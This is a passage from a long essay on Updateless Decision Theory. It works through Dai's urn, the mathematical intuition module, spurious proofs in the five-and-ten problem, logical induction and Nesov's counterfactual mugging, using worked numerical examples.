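| Press only on green | 10 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Press only on red | 10 | 0.5 | 9.5 |

The best policies preserve the song in just one world. UDT1.1 would choose one of them and so press the button in only one world. An agent that conditions on the colour of the sign instead drops the other world from its list and applies the same preference to what remains. When it sees green, the song survives in the one remaining world only if it presses, so it compares 10 − 1 = 9 with 0 and presses. It reasons the same way when it sees red. By the prior weights, its policy of always pressing is worth 9, half a point less than the best available.

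The sum can't be split here because the value of pressing on green depends on what S returns for "red". If S presses on red, the song is already safe, so pressing on green only lowers the sum. If S doesn't, pressing on green adds 10.

How an updating agent with such a preference should act is debatable. A Bayesian could still count the other world when judging whether the song has survived, since an agent can care about a world it has ruled out as the actual one. But it would then no longer be maximising expected utility over the worlds it still considers possible, as the standard recipe requires. The example therefore counts against the general equivalence, but it doesn't show that either way of treating unrealised worlds is irrational. Most ordinary decisions don't involve such a preference.

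### Ten balls in an urn

In Dai's example of the urn with five red and five white balls, the evidence arrives in stages and the agent has to respond many times. *Towards a New Decision Theory* presents the urn as a short program that takes a number n. Each n from 1 to 10! (3,628,800) stands for one order in which the ten balls can leave the urn. The agent knows the program but not the number, so we can treat each order as a possible world with a prior weight of 1/3,628,800.

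For each draw, the program calls S with the colours drawn so far and treats the answer q as a probability of red. If the ball is red, it adds the base-2 logarithm of q to the score. If the ball is white, it adds the logarithm of 1 − q. These logarithms are zero or negative, and a confident wrong forecast lowers the score more than a cautious wrong one.

Suppose the first ball was red. Exactly half of the orders, 1,814,400, begin with a red ball, and only these call S with the input "red". Of these, 806,400 have a red ball next and 1,008,000 have a white one. As shares of the total prior weight, the agent's forecast reaches about 0.222 with a red ball next and 0.278 with a white one. It has no effect on the orders that began with white, so it should choose q to maximise

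0.222 × log q + 0.278 × log(1 − q).

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.222/q = 0.278/(1 − q), so q is 0.222/0.5, or 4/9. This is the proportion of red balls among the nine left in the urn, and also the posterior probability a Bayesian would state. After any history, the same calculation gives a best forecast of r/m, where m is the number of balls remaining and r is the number of those that are red.

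Dai prints a sample run in which the balls come out red, red, white, white, red, red, red, white, white, white. The forecasts fall after the two reds and return to 0.5 after the two whites. Once the fifth red ball is gone, the agent forecasts 0 for the last three draws and loses no more points. Its final score is about −7.98.

Every other order would have given the same final score. The total is the logarithm of the product of the probabilities the agent gave to the colours that came up, and for any order that product is 5! × 5!/10!, or 1/252. An agent that had to give the same forecast at every draw would do best with 0.5, which would score −10. The agent in Dai's example scores about 2.02 points higher by responding to the colours, even though it gives every order the same weight from the first draw to the last.

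The urn doesn't quite fit the assumptions of the derivation, because each world calls S ten times with ten different inputs, so its final score depends on ten outputs. The result still holds because the score is a sum with one part for each draw. Each part depends only on the forecast for that draw, and the forecasts don't influence which balls come out. We can therefore group the parts by input, as we grouped whole worlds, and choose each forecast separately. If the program multiplied the points from different draws, or gave a prize only for reaching a certain total, the best forecast at one draw could depend on the forecasts at others, so we couldn't choose each one separately.

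### The agent that was supposed to ignore evidence

One of the forum objector's examples was blackjack. A defender of UDT replied in the same discussion that the player still adds up utilities over all the worlds with their original weights. But the way the player plays this hand doesn't affect how they would play different cards, so the worlds with those cards add the same amount to the total for every move. Only the worlds with the present cards can affect which move is best.

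The same reply applies to a lottery ticket that the buyer knows has lost. Suppose a ticket costs 1 and has a one in a hundred chance of winning 200. Before the draw, buying it is worth 0.01 × 200 − 1 = 1. After the draw, the seller offers the ticket to someone who has seen that it lost. The worlds where it won still have a weight of 0.01, but in those worlds the buyer sees a winning number, so S receives a different input. Buying on the input "this ticket lost" costs 1 in worlds with a total weight of 0.99 and never wins anything. This contributes −0.99 to the expected value, so a UDT agent refuses.

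The objector also worried that UDT would encourage the sunk cost fallacy, in which people continue with a bad project because they have already spent money on it. UDT doesn't do this in ordinary cases. If the money is gone in every world that passes the present input to S, whatever S returns, then the loss lowers every score by the same amount and doesn't affect the choice.

The objection is appealing partly because it confuses the weights an agent keeps with the prices at which it will bet. Before it sees the sign, the button agent should pay up to 0.5 for a ticket that pays 1 in good worlds. Buying the ticket at price c when the sign is green adds 0.45 × (1 − c) − 0.05 × c, or 0.45 − 0.5c, to its expected payoff, which is a gain at any price below 0.9. Someone who inferred the agent's beliefs from its bets would conclude that it had updated from 0.5 to 0.9, even though its prior weight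 on good worlds stayed at 0.5.

An agent whose betting prices never moved would be open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose that before the sign appears, the agent pays 0.45 for a ticket worth 1 if the world is good and the sign is green, and 0.25 for a ticket worth 0.5 if the sign is red. Both prices are fair by the prior weights. If the sign is red, the agent collects 0.5 after spending 0.70, a loss of 0.20. If the sign is green, the first ticket now pays 1 in good worlds, but an agent that still valued such a ticket at 0.5 would be willing to sell it for 0.5, losing the same 0.20.

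A UDT agent keeps the ticket on green. Selling it would bring in 0.5 in worlds with a total weight of 0.5, which contributes 0.25, but would give up a payment of 1 in worlds with a weight of 0.45, for a net contribution of −0.20. The objector was right that a good decision theory must let evidence change an agent's bets, but the agent can do this without changing its weights.

Another participant in the discussion took the more radical view that an observation changes the decision problem without giving the agent new knowledge. It replaces the agent with a modified one that can affect different places in the environment. In the button example, S on "green" and S on "red" are like two agents with the same prior and utilities who control the button in different worlds. One controls it in worlds weighted 0.45 good and 0.05 bad, and the other in worlds weighted 0.05 good and 0.45 bad.

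That description fits the algorithm, but we can still talk about what the agent knows in the ordinary way. An agent that has seen a green sign can report that the sign is green and that most of the worlds where it sees green are good. It could even calculate the posterior and use it as a shortcut for choosing, since updating would produce its best policy here. UDT requires only that the prior justify this policy, so the agent can follow a rule of updating wherever that rule scores best.

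The original objector replied that the constant terms are harmless only if checking that they are constant takes no work. A Bayesian can discard a world that doesn't fit the evidence without checking whether the present choice affects it, but a UDT agent has to check, and in blackjack there are a great many other hands to consider. The defender answered that UDT is meant to define what an agent ought to maximise, and that efficient ways of approximating it can come later. This answers the charge that UDT gives bad advice about blackjack. But where the conditions of the derivation hold, conditioning recommends the same acts and usually takes less work, so any case for UDT has to come from situations where those conditions fail.

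## The mathematical intuition module: how the agent estimates what its choice affects

The table of worlds for the button listed the input that each world passes to S, so the agent could see which outcomes depended on its choice. A UDT agent would normally have to work this out from the world programs. *Towards a New Decision Theory* assigns this task to a "mathematical intuition subroutine", which lets the agent form beliefs about the likely consequences of its choices. Dai left the subroutine unspecified because he considered how to handle mathematical uncertainty an open problem.

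An agent that has the complete source code of a world program, including its own, has all the information it needs to determine how the program runs, but it may not have time to work it out. Similarly, the millionth decimal digit of √2 is fixed, but most people could only give each possible digit a one in ten chance. Doubt about what a fully specified computation returns is called logical uncertainty. It differs from doubt about whether milk is sour, which comes from missing information. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for logical uncertainty, because it requires anything that follows from the axioms to have a probability of 1, even before anyone has found the proof.

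### What the module takes in and gives out

The mathematical intuition module is the function M in the UDT1 formula. It takes an input and a possible output and returns probabilities for how the world programs would run. Dai generally seems to assume that M can read the full source code of the world programs, but McAllister notes that the formalism doesn't require this. M needs only enough information to estimate how the programs would respond to different outputs.

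To produce these probabilities, M has to find every point where a world program calls S with input X. In the example of the sign that is right 90% of the time, M has to identify the calls to S with "green" in some good worlds and some bad ones.

M also has to recognise computations that depend on S without calling it. A commenter on cousin_it's 2010 forum post *What a reduction of “could” could look like* imagines a world program that contains two differently written versions of the agent. The agent knows its own code in a third version, which the world program never mentions. If the agent can prove that all three versions give the same output, it can choose as though the world program called the third version directly.

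Where the agent can't prove such a relation, M has to estimate it. Dai's program for counterfactual mugging contains a function that forecasts what S will return, and the agent must inspect this function to judge its accuracy. M then has to determine how much more likely the function is to forecast payment if S pays.

### A faulty module at the button

When a UDT1 agent sees a green sign, M must also estimate what S returns for "red", because the sum still includes the worlds with a red sign. Pressing when the sign is green adds 3.9 to the sum and pressing when it is red subtracts 4.9, so the scores depend on how M connects the two responses.

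| What M assumes about the response to red | Score of pressing on green | Score of leaving on green | Choice on green |
|---|---|---|---|
| S leaves the button alone on red in either case | 3.9 | 0 | Press |
| S presses on red in either case | −1 | −4.9 | Press |
| S does the same on red as on green | −1 | 0 | Leave |
| S does the opposite on red | 3.9 | −4.9 | Press |

If M models the responses as independent, pressing scores 3.9 higher and the agent acts as a Bayesian would. If M models them as having to match, as in the case where the owner poured the sour milk, it scores pressing on green as though the agent always pressed, and the agent refuses to press. This mistake is easy to make because both calls run the same code, and their responses would have to match if their inputs were the same.

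M can also be partly wrong without doing harm. Let r be the probability that S presses on red if it presses on green, and s the probability that it presses on red if it doesn't press on green. Pressing on green scores 3.9 − 4.9r, and not pressing scores −4.9s. Pressing is better as long as r − s is below 3.9/4.9, or about 0.8, so only a strong false connection between the two presses changes the choice.

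Experience wouldn't necessarily correct this error. An agent whose M assumes its two responses match also compares −1 with 0 when it sees red, and again doesn't press. Its responses then match, as M predicted, and it gets 0 instead of the 3.9 it could have got.

UDT1.1 avoids this error for the same reason it did with the milk, but it still relies on M to identify any other computations that depend on the policy.

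M can also make the opposite error and miss a real dependence. Suppose that in the bad worlds with a red sign, a machine operates the button instead of the agent. The machine runs a program that looks nothing like S but always returns what S would return for "green". Pressing on green now affects those worlds too, so it contributes 4.5 − 0.6 − 5.4 = −1.5. If M detects only explicit calls to S, the agent still calculates 3.9 and presses. UDT1.1 would make the same mistake with the same M. Neither assuming connections readily nor assuming them reluctantly is a safe default, because each leads to a loss in one of these two cases.

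### Whether a designer may choose the module's values

McAllister solved the problem of the two copies that must return different letters by using an M that is certain which letter each copy returns. His solution led to a dispute about where M's values may come from. Nesov called it cheating, because McAllister had chosen the answers first and then attributed them to M. McAllister replied that he had only meant to show that some UDT1 agent gets the prize.

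He then tried to derive a successful M from three conditions that don't mention which outcome is best:

- M is certain about what would follow from each output.
- The agent actually receives the utility that M leads it to expect.
- If someone interfered with one copy and changed only its output, the world would run as M predicted for that output.

McAllister worked through the possible values and found that only two versions of M meet the conditions. In one, copy 1 returns A and copy 2 returns B, and in the other they do the reverse. The copies get the prize in either version. The conditions rule out any M that makes one copy's letter depend on the other's.

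Nesov asked which of the two M would produce. Nothing in the problem favours either, so he thought M should be uncertain. In his view, M is a general algorithm that works from the world programs and gives better estimates with more computing time. A designer can choose the algorithm but not its result for a particular game. McAllister answered that an alphabetical tie-break would settle this case, though he was not optimistic that his conditions would be enough in general.

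His caution was justified. In the variant where Omega pays each copy $10 if both return B and $1 if both return A, an M that assigns probability 1 to each copy returning A meets all three conditions, but the copies don't get the $10. Conditions like these can rule out some bad modules, but they don't identify a good one.

Dai asked whether the approach could handle two agents that differ only in their preferences. In his example, both get nothing if they make the same choice. If they choose differently, one gets 4 and the other gets 5, depending on who chose what. He saw no principled way for them to settle which of them gets 5.

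### Searching for proofs

A general algorithm of the kind Nesov wanted exists for a restricted class of problems. In *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, cousin_it replaces M's probabilities with mathematical proofs. The agent and the world are deterministic programs, and the agent has the source code of both. The agent searches for proofs, up to a fixed maximum length, of statements of the form "if the agent returns a, the world returns u", where u is a utility. It then returns the a paired with the highest u it has found.

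The post tests this on Newcomb's problem, in which an agent may take only a large box or both the large box and a small one. The small box contains $1,000, and the large one contains $1,000,000 only if a predictor expected the agent to take it alone. In cousin_it's version, the world program calls the agent itself to determine whether to fill the large box. The agent can easily prove that taking only the large box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000, so it takes only the large box.

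This is surprising because only one of the two statements has a true premise. In formal logic, an "if … then" statement with a false premise counts as true, whatever comes after "then". Since the agent takes one box, it is also true in this sense that if it takes both, it gets a billion dollars. But if the agent found a proof of that statement, it would act on the highest payoff, take both boxes and receive $1,000, so it would have proved something false from its axioms. If the axioms are sound, the agent can't find such a proof.

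This also gives some protection against payoffs that are too low. If the agent could prove that it would not take the large box alone, it could also prove that taking only that box yields a billion dollars. It would then take only that box, contradicting the first proof. So the agent can't prove in advance which option it will reject, if its search runs long enough to reach the absurd payoff.

A proof-based agent that saw the green sign would have more difficulty. If the world program returns the weighted sum over all four kinds of world, the agent must prove that S doesn't press on red before it can prove that pressing on green yields 3.9. But participants in the discussion point out that an agent can hardly prove its own choice, because it would have to show that it won't find a proof of a higher payoff for some other choice. That would amount to proving its own axioms consistent, which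 Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for a sound system of this kind. A proof-based version of UDT1.1 could instead search for statements of the form "if S follows policy f, the world returns u". There are only four policies, and each payoff takes a short calculation.

The method has other limits. It works only if the world depends on the agent's output alone and not, for instance, on how long the agent thinks. According to cousin_it, the method also explains only what an agent means by "could" when it considers its own options, and would fail if one agent used it to reason about another. In the discussion, he agreed that the method was completely impractical.

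### The five-and-ten problem

The protection against low payoffs depends on the details of the search. In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) studied an agent that considers possible payoffs for each act in a certain order and accepts the first one it can prove. To avoid an endless search, the agent uses an oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether a statement has a proof in standard arithmetic.

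The agent can take 5 or 10, and the world gives it whatever it takes. An agent that knows enough about its own search may nevertheless take the 5:

1. Suppose there is a proof that the agent takes the 5.
2. There is then also a proof that it doesn't take the 10.
3. Because a false premise makes any conditional true, there is a proof that if the agent takes the 10, it gets 0.
4. If the agent's search considers 0 before 10, it accepts this payoff for the second option, compares 5 with 0, and takes the 5.

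So if there is a proof that the agent takes the 5, the agent takes the 5. Arithmetic can prove this conditional because the search order is known. By Löb's theorem, whenever arithmetic can prove "if S has a proof, S is true" for some statement S, it can also prove S. Arithmetic therefore proves that the agent takes the 5, and if arithmetic is sound, the agent does take it.

The statement that taking the 10 yields 0 is called a spurious counterfactual. It is logically true only because the agent never takes the 10, and it doesn't reflect what the 10 is worth. Like the button agent that expected its responses to match, this agent makes a choice that prevents it from discovering its error.

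Nesov's remedy is known as "playing chicken with the universe". Before it compares payoffs, the agent checks whether there is a proof that it won't take some act. If there is, it immediately takes that act. A sound system has no such proof, because the agent would make it false. So there is no proof that the agent won't take the 10, and the spurious argument fails at its second step.

Benson-Tilsen proves that for this class of agents, only a strategy of this kind guarantees the best outcome. The agent can achieve this by first checking, for every act, whether it can prove that the act yields at least the highest possible payoff. But he finds this remedy unsatisfactory because the agent seems to undermine its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the remedy.

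*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (cousin_it, 2012) describes a similar failure in an agent that receives its proofs from a separate program. The world pays 5 for one act and 10 for anything else. The program searches for a proof that the first act pays 5 and that any other act would pay no more than 5. If it found one, the agent would take the first act, and the claim about the other acts would be true because the agent took none of them. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, so the program finds it and the agent gets 5 instead of 10.

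Every step of that proof is valid, so a mathematical intuition module can be bad even if it produces only valid arguments. A designer could build such a module by accident. Suppose the world program performs a long calculation before it pays the 10. The ordinary proof that the second act is better becomes longer, while the spurious proof stays about the same length because it can ignore the calculation. A module that first considers acts with short proofs might then find the spurious proof first.

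### Probabilities in place of proofs

Some choices are obvious even though the agent can't prove their exact payoffs. In one of cousin_it's examples, A pays $5 and B pays $10, and the agent gets another $1 if anyone ever proves a contradiction in standard arithmetic. B is better, but an agent that looks for a proof of each total won't find one. Nesov suggested comparing ranges instead. A pays $5 or $6 and B pays $10 or $11, so the agent can choose B.

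Another participant replied with a case where ranges aren't enough. A pays $5, plus $6 if someone proves that P ≠ NP, a conjecture about the limits of fast computation that most computer scientists believe. B pays $10, plus $5 if someone proves that P = NP. B's range of $10 to $15 is higher than A's range of $5 to $11, but if someone proves that P ≠ NP, A pays $11 and B pays $10. Someone who thinks a proof of P = NP is impossible should choose A if they think a proof of P ≠ NP is more than 5/6 likely. This requires assigning a probability to an unsettled mathematical question, as Dai's original module does.

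A commenter under *What a reduction of "could" could look like* showed that accurate probabilities can also mislead an agent. Suppose the agent would get 1,000 for the first act and 5 for the second. A module assigns 99% probability to both "if the agent takes the first act, it gets 1" and "if the agent takes the second act, it gets 5". The agent therefore takes the second act, and both statements are true, the first only because the agent didn't take the first act. A designer who rewarded the module for giving high probabilities to true statements would find nothing wrong with it. Another participant concluded, after spending some time on Dai's idea, that it couldn't work without far too many assumptions about how well the module behaves.

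Part of the trouble comes from using "if … then" statements. Suppose an agent thinks it has a 1% chance of taking the 10, and is certain that doing so would yield 10. It should give a probability of 99% to "if the agent takes the 10, it gets 0", because that statement counts as true whenever the agent doesn't take the 10. A conditional probability avoids this because it covers only the cases where the agent takes the 10. The agent gets 0 in none of those cases, so the conditional probability of getting 0 is zero.

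In Benson-Tilsen's description of Dai's theory, the agent conditions its beliefs on the statement that its algorithm always follows a certain policy, calculates the expected utility, and repeats this for every policy. If the agent is certain it won't follow a policy, the calculation divides by zero, so the five-and-ten problem returns in another form. The obvious counterpart of playing chicken is to take any act whose probability is 0, but in the probabilistic framework that Benson-Tilsen considers, this might only give such acts an infinitely small probability.

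Conditional probabilities can mislead even when they are well defined. Suppose an agent would take the 10 only if its hardware malfunctioned, and a malfunction would reduce its payoff by 8. It therefore expects only 2 if it takes the 10, so it takes the 5. Taking the 10 is evidence of a malfunction but doesn't cause one. The button agent could make the same mistake if it were unsure whether its code always pressed or never pressed. Pressing on green would be evidence that it also presses on red, so the agent wouldn't press.

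A logical counterfactual is meant to avoid this. It describes what would happen if a computation returned a different result and everything unrelated to that result stayed the same. On this approach, taking the 10 is worth 10 because the hardware would be no more likely to malfunction. But "unrelated" is hard to define. If S returned "press" instead of "leave", a program that always gives the same output as S should change too, while a program that happened to agree with S on one occasion should not. Altering only the agent's physical state isn't enough, because an exact copy elsewhere would still return "leave". Logical counterfactuals are supposed to capture influence alone, but they lack a definition as clear as that of conditional probabilities, which can treat evidence as influence.

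Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats each probability as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the statement is true. The algorithm adjusts its prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Over time, the prices of provable statements approach 1, and the algorithm can learn patterns among statements long before it can prove them individually.

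This is a substantial answer to how an agent could have sensible beliefs about computations it can't finish. It is less help in estimating what would have followed from an act the agent never takes. A bet on what happens if the agent takes the 10 is called off when the agent takes the 5, so no trader profits by correcting a bad estimate. The guarantee also covers only long-run performance, and a UDT agent may have to make an important choice early.

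### An agent that computes too much

An agent that improves its mathematical beliefs is also updating, though not on observations. UDT allows M to revise its estimates of how the world programs run. Suppose pressing the button is good if the trillionth decimal of π is even and bad if it is odd. Before calculating the digit, M might give each possibility a probability of 0.5. Afterwards it gives one of them a probability of 1, and the agent presses or doesn't press accordingly.

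This usually helps, but it costs the agent money in a version of Newcomb's problem called "agent simulates predictor". The agent has far more computing power than the predictor, so it can work out the predictor's forecast. It then treats the contents of the large box as fixed and takes both boxes, because the small one adds $1,000 either way. The predictor can't run the agent's whole calculation, but it can foresee this conclusion by general reasoning, so it leaves the large box empty. The agent gets $1,000, while a person who couldn't simulate the predictor might take one box and get $1,000,000.

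*agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* describes a failure in which the agent can prove that taking one box yields $0 but can't prove that it yields $1,000,000. In the post's models, the agent's axioms don't establish that the predictor's axioms are consistent, and the agent is arguably right to take both boxes. The post still treats the result as worrying, because the agent proves only the unfavourable statement when it should prove both or neither.

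Nesov questioned whether the problem was fair. If the forecast doesn't depend on the agent's decision, he argued, the predictor might as well be a rock with "two boxes" written on it, and no decision theory can do well against that. Another participant answered that the predictor does respond to the kind of agent it faces. It reasons that this agent will calculate the forecast, regard it as settled, and take both boxes whatever the forecast is. An agent that the predictor could expect to ignore the forecast would find $1,000,000 in the large box.

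This reply treats the agent's use of computed facts like the traveller's use of observations in Parfit's hitchhiker. In both cases, the agent loses because someone foresees how it will respond to what it learns. The natural extension of UDT is therefore an agent that is also updateless about logical facts. It would choose a policy based on its early mathematical beliefs and follow that policy in responding to later calculations.

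But an agent can't set aside everything it has computed. Without any calculation, it wouldn't know that 4.5 is more than 0.6 or that its world programs call S. It has to choose its policy using some mathematical facts and not others, and it must decide which to use before it knows the rest. Its policy may rest on poor mathematical guesses if it chooses too early, but if it waits too long, it may already have computed the predictor's forecast.

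One suggestion is to let the agent decide whether to simulate the predictor and whether to use the result. An agent might prove that using a long calculation would leave it with only $1,000, and then ignore that calculation. The versions of UDT under discussion in 2010 could not do this, or as cousin_it put it, they had "no concept of 'stop thinking'". Thirteen years later, a participant revisited his list of open problems and judged this one still unsolved. He thought it seemed to call for logical updatelessness, but that nobody yet knew how to achieve that without creating other difficulties.

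## When a choice still reaches worlds the agent has not observed

A machine that imitates the agent is enough to make a UDT agent and a Bayesian act differently. As before, the machine is in the bad worlds with a red sign, and it presses the button if the agent would press on green. This time the agent can press the button in those worlds too. The harm occurs only once, even if both press. We assume that the agent's mathematical intuition module recognises what the machine does.

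The machine's presses cost 5.4, so pressing on green scores 3.9 − 5.4 = −1.5 and the UDT agent leaves the button alone.

After a green sign, the machine raises the agent's influence over bad worlds from 0.05 back to 0.5, while its influence over good worlds stays at 0.45. The agent can still tell that nine tenths of the worlds where it sees green are good, but its choice now also affects worlds where it doesn't see green.

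A Bayesian who sees green rules out every world with a red sign, and so no longer considers the machine. The Bayesian still values pressing at 7.8, and presses. It also presses on red. Because it knows it would have pressed on green, it expects the machine to press in the bad worlds whatever the Bayesian does now. Its own press adds no harm there and gains 10 in the good worlds, which have a posterior probability of 0.1, so pressing is worth 1 more than not pressing.

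| Policy | Value without the machine | Value with the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Never press | 0 | 0 |
| Always press | −1 | −1 |
| Press only on green | 3.9 | −1.5 |
| Press only on red | −4.9 | −4.9 |

The Bayesian's policy has an expected value of −1 under the prior. An agent that never looked at the sign would not press the button and would get 0, so looking has made the Bayesian worse off.

UDT1.1 picks the best row and never presses. UDT1 can end up pressing on both colors. If it expects to press on red, it also presses on green, because pressing scores −1 and not pressing scores −4.9. If it expects to press on green, it also presses on red, because pressing scores −1 and not pressing scores −1.5. Each expectation is then correct, and the agent loses 1 on average, much like the two copies that each settled for $1.

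The machine changes the UDT agent's choice only if it imitates the agent reliably enough. If it imitates the agent with probability q and otherwise does nothing, pressing on green scores 3.9 − 5.4q for an agent that doesn't press on red. This score falls to zero at q = 3.9/5.4, or about 0.72, and the UDT agent stops pressing on green only when q is above that.

### Counterfactual mugging

Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* describes the best-known problem of this kind. Omega, which the agent knows to be honest, has tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, and Omega asks the agent for $100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicted that the agent would pay on tails.

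Nesov rules out several easy reasons for paying. The agent will never meet Omega again, so paying can't improve its prospects in later muggings. He also stipulates that the coin is deterministic and would land the same way in almost every branch of a quantum universe, so the agent can't assume that a version of itself in another branch has received the money.

| World | Prior weight | Result if S pays on tails | Result if S refuses on tails |
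|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.5 | +$10,000 | $0 |
| Tails | 0.5 | −$100 | $0 |

Paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 under the prior weights, and refusing has an expected value of $0. An agent that conditions on tails drops the first row, compares −$100 with $0, and refuses. A UDT agent keeps both rows and pays, because Omega's prediction makes the result on heads depend on what S returns on tails.

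Dai's program for the mugging, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, swaps Nesov's heads and tails and gives the agent $100 to start with. Under Nesov's assignment of heads and tails, an agent that pays ends with nothing on tails and $10,100 on heads, an average of $5,050. An agent that refuses ends with $100 either way, so the difference is again $4,950.

The mugging separates UDT from its two main rivals, causal and evidential decision theory. According to LessWrong's older wiki page, *Counterfactual Mugging*, agents following either rival refuse to pay. Causal decision theory counts only an act's effects, and the only effect of paying on tails is the loss. Evidential decision theory also counts what an act is evidence for, but an agent that has conditioned on tails gives heads zero probability, so evidence about what Omega would have done on heads doesn't affect its choice.

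Parfit's hitchhiker has a similar structure, with the desert as the world that the traveller in town no longer observes. On the earlier values, if the driver judges people correctly with probability r, a policy of paying is worth 9r and a policy of refusing is worth 10(1 − r), so paying is better when r is above 10/19, or about 0.53. But travellers who pay are alive partly because they would pay, while an agent that pays Omega on tails has received nothing and never will. And if the driver is never wrong, nobody who would refuse reaches town, whereas an agent that refuses Omega keeps its $100. UDT's recommendation to pay is therefore harder to justify in the mugging.

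### What the prediction must depend on

Omega doesn't have to be a perfect predictor. Let a be the probability that it predicts payment if S pays on tails, and b the probability that it predicts payment if S refuses. For an agent that values every dollar equally, paying is worth 5,000a − 50 and refusing is worth 5,000b, so paying is better whenever a − b is more than 0.01. Dai says only that paying must make the favourable prediction more likely "by a sufficiently large margin", which here is one percentage point.

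Paying is the better choice even if Omega is right only 51% of the time about both agents that pay and agents that refuse. In that case a is 0.51 and b is 0.49, so paying is worth $2,500 and refusing $2,450. But suppose that 95% of agents pay, and that Omega predicts payment for everyone without examining them. Its predictions are right 95% of the time, but a and b are both 1, so an agent loses nothing by refusing. A record of accurate predictions is therefore not enough to justify paying, and the agent also needs to know whether the prediction would have been different if it had chosen differently.

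The agent also has to consider other predictors that might respond to the same choice. A commenter under *Counterfactual Mugging* invented No-mega, which asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to any agent that would have refused to pay Omega. If the prior weights of meeting Omega and No-mega are w and n, paying has an expected value of $4,950w and refusing has an expected value of $10,000n. Paying is better only if n is less than 0.495w, so a UDT agent should refuse Omega if its prior made No-mega at least half as likely as Omega.

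One participant answered that once Omega has appeared, the agent can be almost certain that Omega exists, while No-mega remains very unlikely. This answer relies on conditioning, so a UDT agent can't use it. Meeting Omega doesn't change w or n, and No-mega's payment still depends on what S returns to Omega. Another participant replied that for every No-mega there might just as easily be a predictor that rewards agents for paying. If the two have equal prior weight and offer equal rewards, they cancel out. This is a reasonable view of imaginary predictors, but the prior has to include it from the start.

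### Knowing that the coin landed tails

The agent can be certain how the coin landed and still pay Omega. Suppose that after the coin lands tails, a bystander offers the agent a ticket for $0.99 that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. Nobody offers the ticket on heads, and Omega ignores whether the agent buys it. Buying the ticket gains one cent in the tails world and changes nothing in the heads world, so it adds 0.5 × $0.01 to the agent's expected payoff. The agent therefore buys the ticket and then hands Omega $100.

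Both transactions follow from the same weights of 0.5. The ticket affects only the tails world, so someone who saw only that transaction would conclude that the agent was sure of tails. The payment affects both worlds, so someone who saw only the payment might think that the agent still hoped for heads.

The post *another attempt to explain udt* makes the same point about the mugging. By assumption, the agent's decision affects two universes of equal weight, so learning which one it is in doesn't change the calculation. The post describes Dai's idea as acting as if there were no fact about where the agent is until it finds out: "You're all your copies at once." But the agent that buys the ticket has found out, and it uses what it knows. It pays Omega because knowing which world it is in doesn't stop its choice from affecting the heads world.

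### What the agent could be thinking

Suppose a builder will receive everything the agent earns and doesn't yet know how the coin will land. The builder expects $4,950 more from an agent that pays than from one that refuses, so the builder gives the agent the prior weights and leaves them fixed. McAllister asked what the agent itself could be thinking when it gives up $100 for nothing, and he set out three answers.

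The agent might regard all the possible worlds as equally real. It would then act in all of them at once and sometimes accept a loss in one for a larger gain in another. No world would count as the actual one, and only their weights would distinguish them. McAllister thought this was roughly Dai's view, though he wasn't sure.

Another interpretation is that the agent believes only one world is actual but still cares about what happens in the others. After paying, it is glad that Omega gave it $10,000 in a merely possible world.

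McAllister proposes that the agent cares only about the actual world, and only about whether its act there is right. An act is right if it scores highest on the function the builder installed. The prior weights are part of that function, but they no longer express beliefs. The agent can regard the heads world as impossible and still pay, much as a person might keep a promise without expecting to benefit.

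An agent that values only doing the right thing therefore loses nothing by paying. Omega could truly mug it only by asking it to act wrongly. But we could defend any decision procedure this way, even one that always chose the worst outcome, by saying that its agents value only following it. McAllister offered the proposal as a way to imagine being a UDT agent and did not claim that it supported the theory. After criticism from Nesov, he also limited it to agents whose preferences about one world are independent of what happens in the others, which excludes an agent that wants a song to survive in at least one world.

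### Weights as degrees of care

Dai gave an interpretation of the weights themselves in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), where he considers four possibilities:

- only one world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one it is;
- all the worlds are real, and the weights are beliefs about which one the agent is in;
- some worlds are more real than others, and the weights measure how real each one is;
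- all the worlds are real, and the weights measure how much the agent cares about each one.

He leans towards the last of these. The algorithm allows this interpretation because a weight affects the agent's choices only after being multiplied by a utility. A world with a weight of 0.5 and a prize worth 10,000 contributes 5,000 to the sum, as does a world with a weight of 0.25 and a prize worth 20,000. Nobody could tell from a UDT agent's choices whether it thought the heads world was a real possibility or simply cared about what happened there.

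Dai's main reason is that any prior seems arbitrary. A prior is supposed to describe the beliefs of an agent that has observed nothing, yet every choice of weights contains some information. Even a very general prior, which treats the history of the world as the output of a computer running a random program, depends on which computer we choose. Beliefs without evidence need a justification that seems impossible to give, but Dai thinks people may be allowed arbitrary values. He admits that this moves the problem into ethics and may leave it unsolved. *Probabilities are not the right concept*, a later post that builds partly on Dai's work, also argues that several possible definitions of probability don't really work.

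In the discussion under *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, a critic asked why anyone who could choose what to care about wouldn't care only about worlds where everything goes well. The reply was that people don't choose what they care about, just as they don't make themselves happy by deciding to assign infinite utility to everything. It also asked whether the critic would spend his savings on lottery tickets if someone proved to him that all possible worlds were real. If not, he already seemed to care more about some worlds than others. The critic thought this was a good point, but he also remembered that wishing for things had never made them happen, and he took this as evidence about which world he was in. The interpretation allows him to use such evidence. In most cases a UDT agent would act on it too, because its choice affects only the worlds where it has those memories.

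If weights measure care, paying Omega makes sense. The agent spends $100 in one world to have $10,000 in another that it cares about equally. But this interpretation makes it harder to criticise an agent that refuses. An agent could start out caring about every world that might be its own, and stop caring about each one as the evidence ruled it out. It would then refuse to pay, acting on its values just as the UDT agent does. To show that this agent is irrational, a defender of UDT needs an argument about how values may change, which the interpretation doesn't provide.

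### The case for paying

The most direct argument for paying is that it is the best policy before the toss. A commenter under *Counterfactual Mugging* asks us to imagine Omega telling us that it would have given us $10,000, but it simulated us and we refused to pay. We would then wish we were the sort of person who pays, and being that sort of person requires paying when the time comes. Another commenter objects that the time for weighing both outcomes has passed, since Omega has already tossed the coin and the agent has lost.

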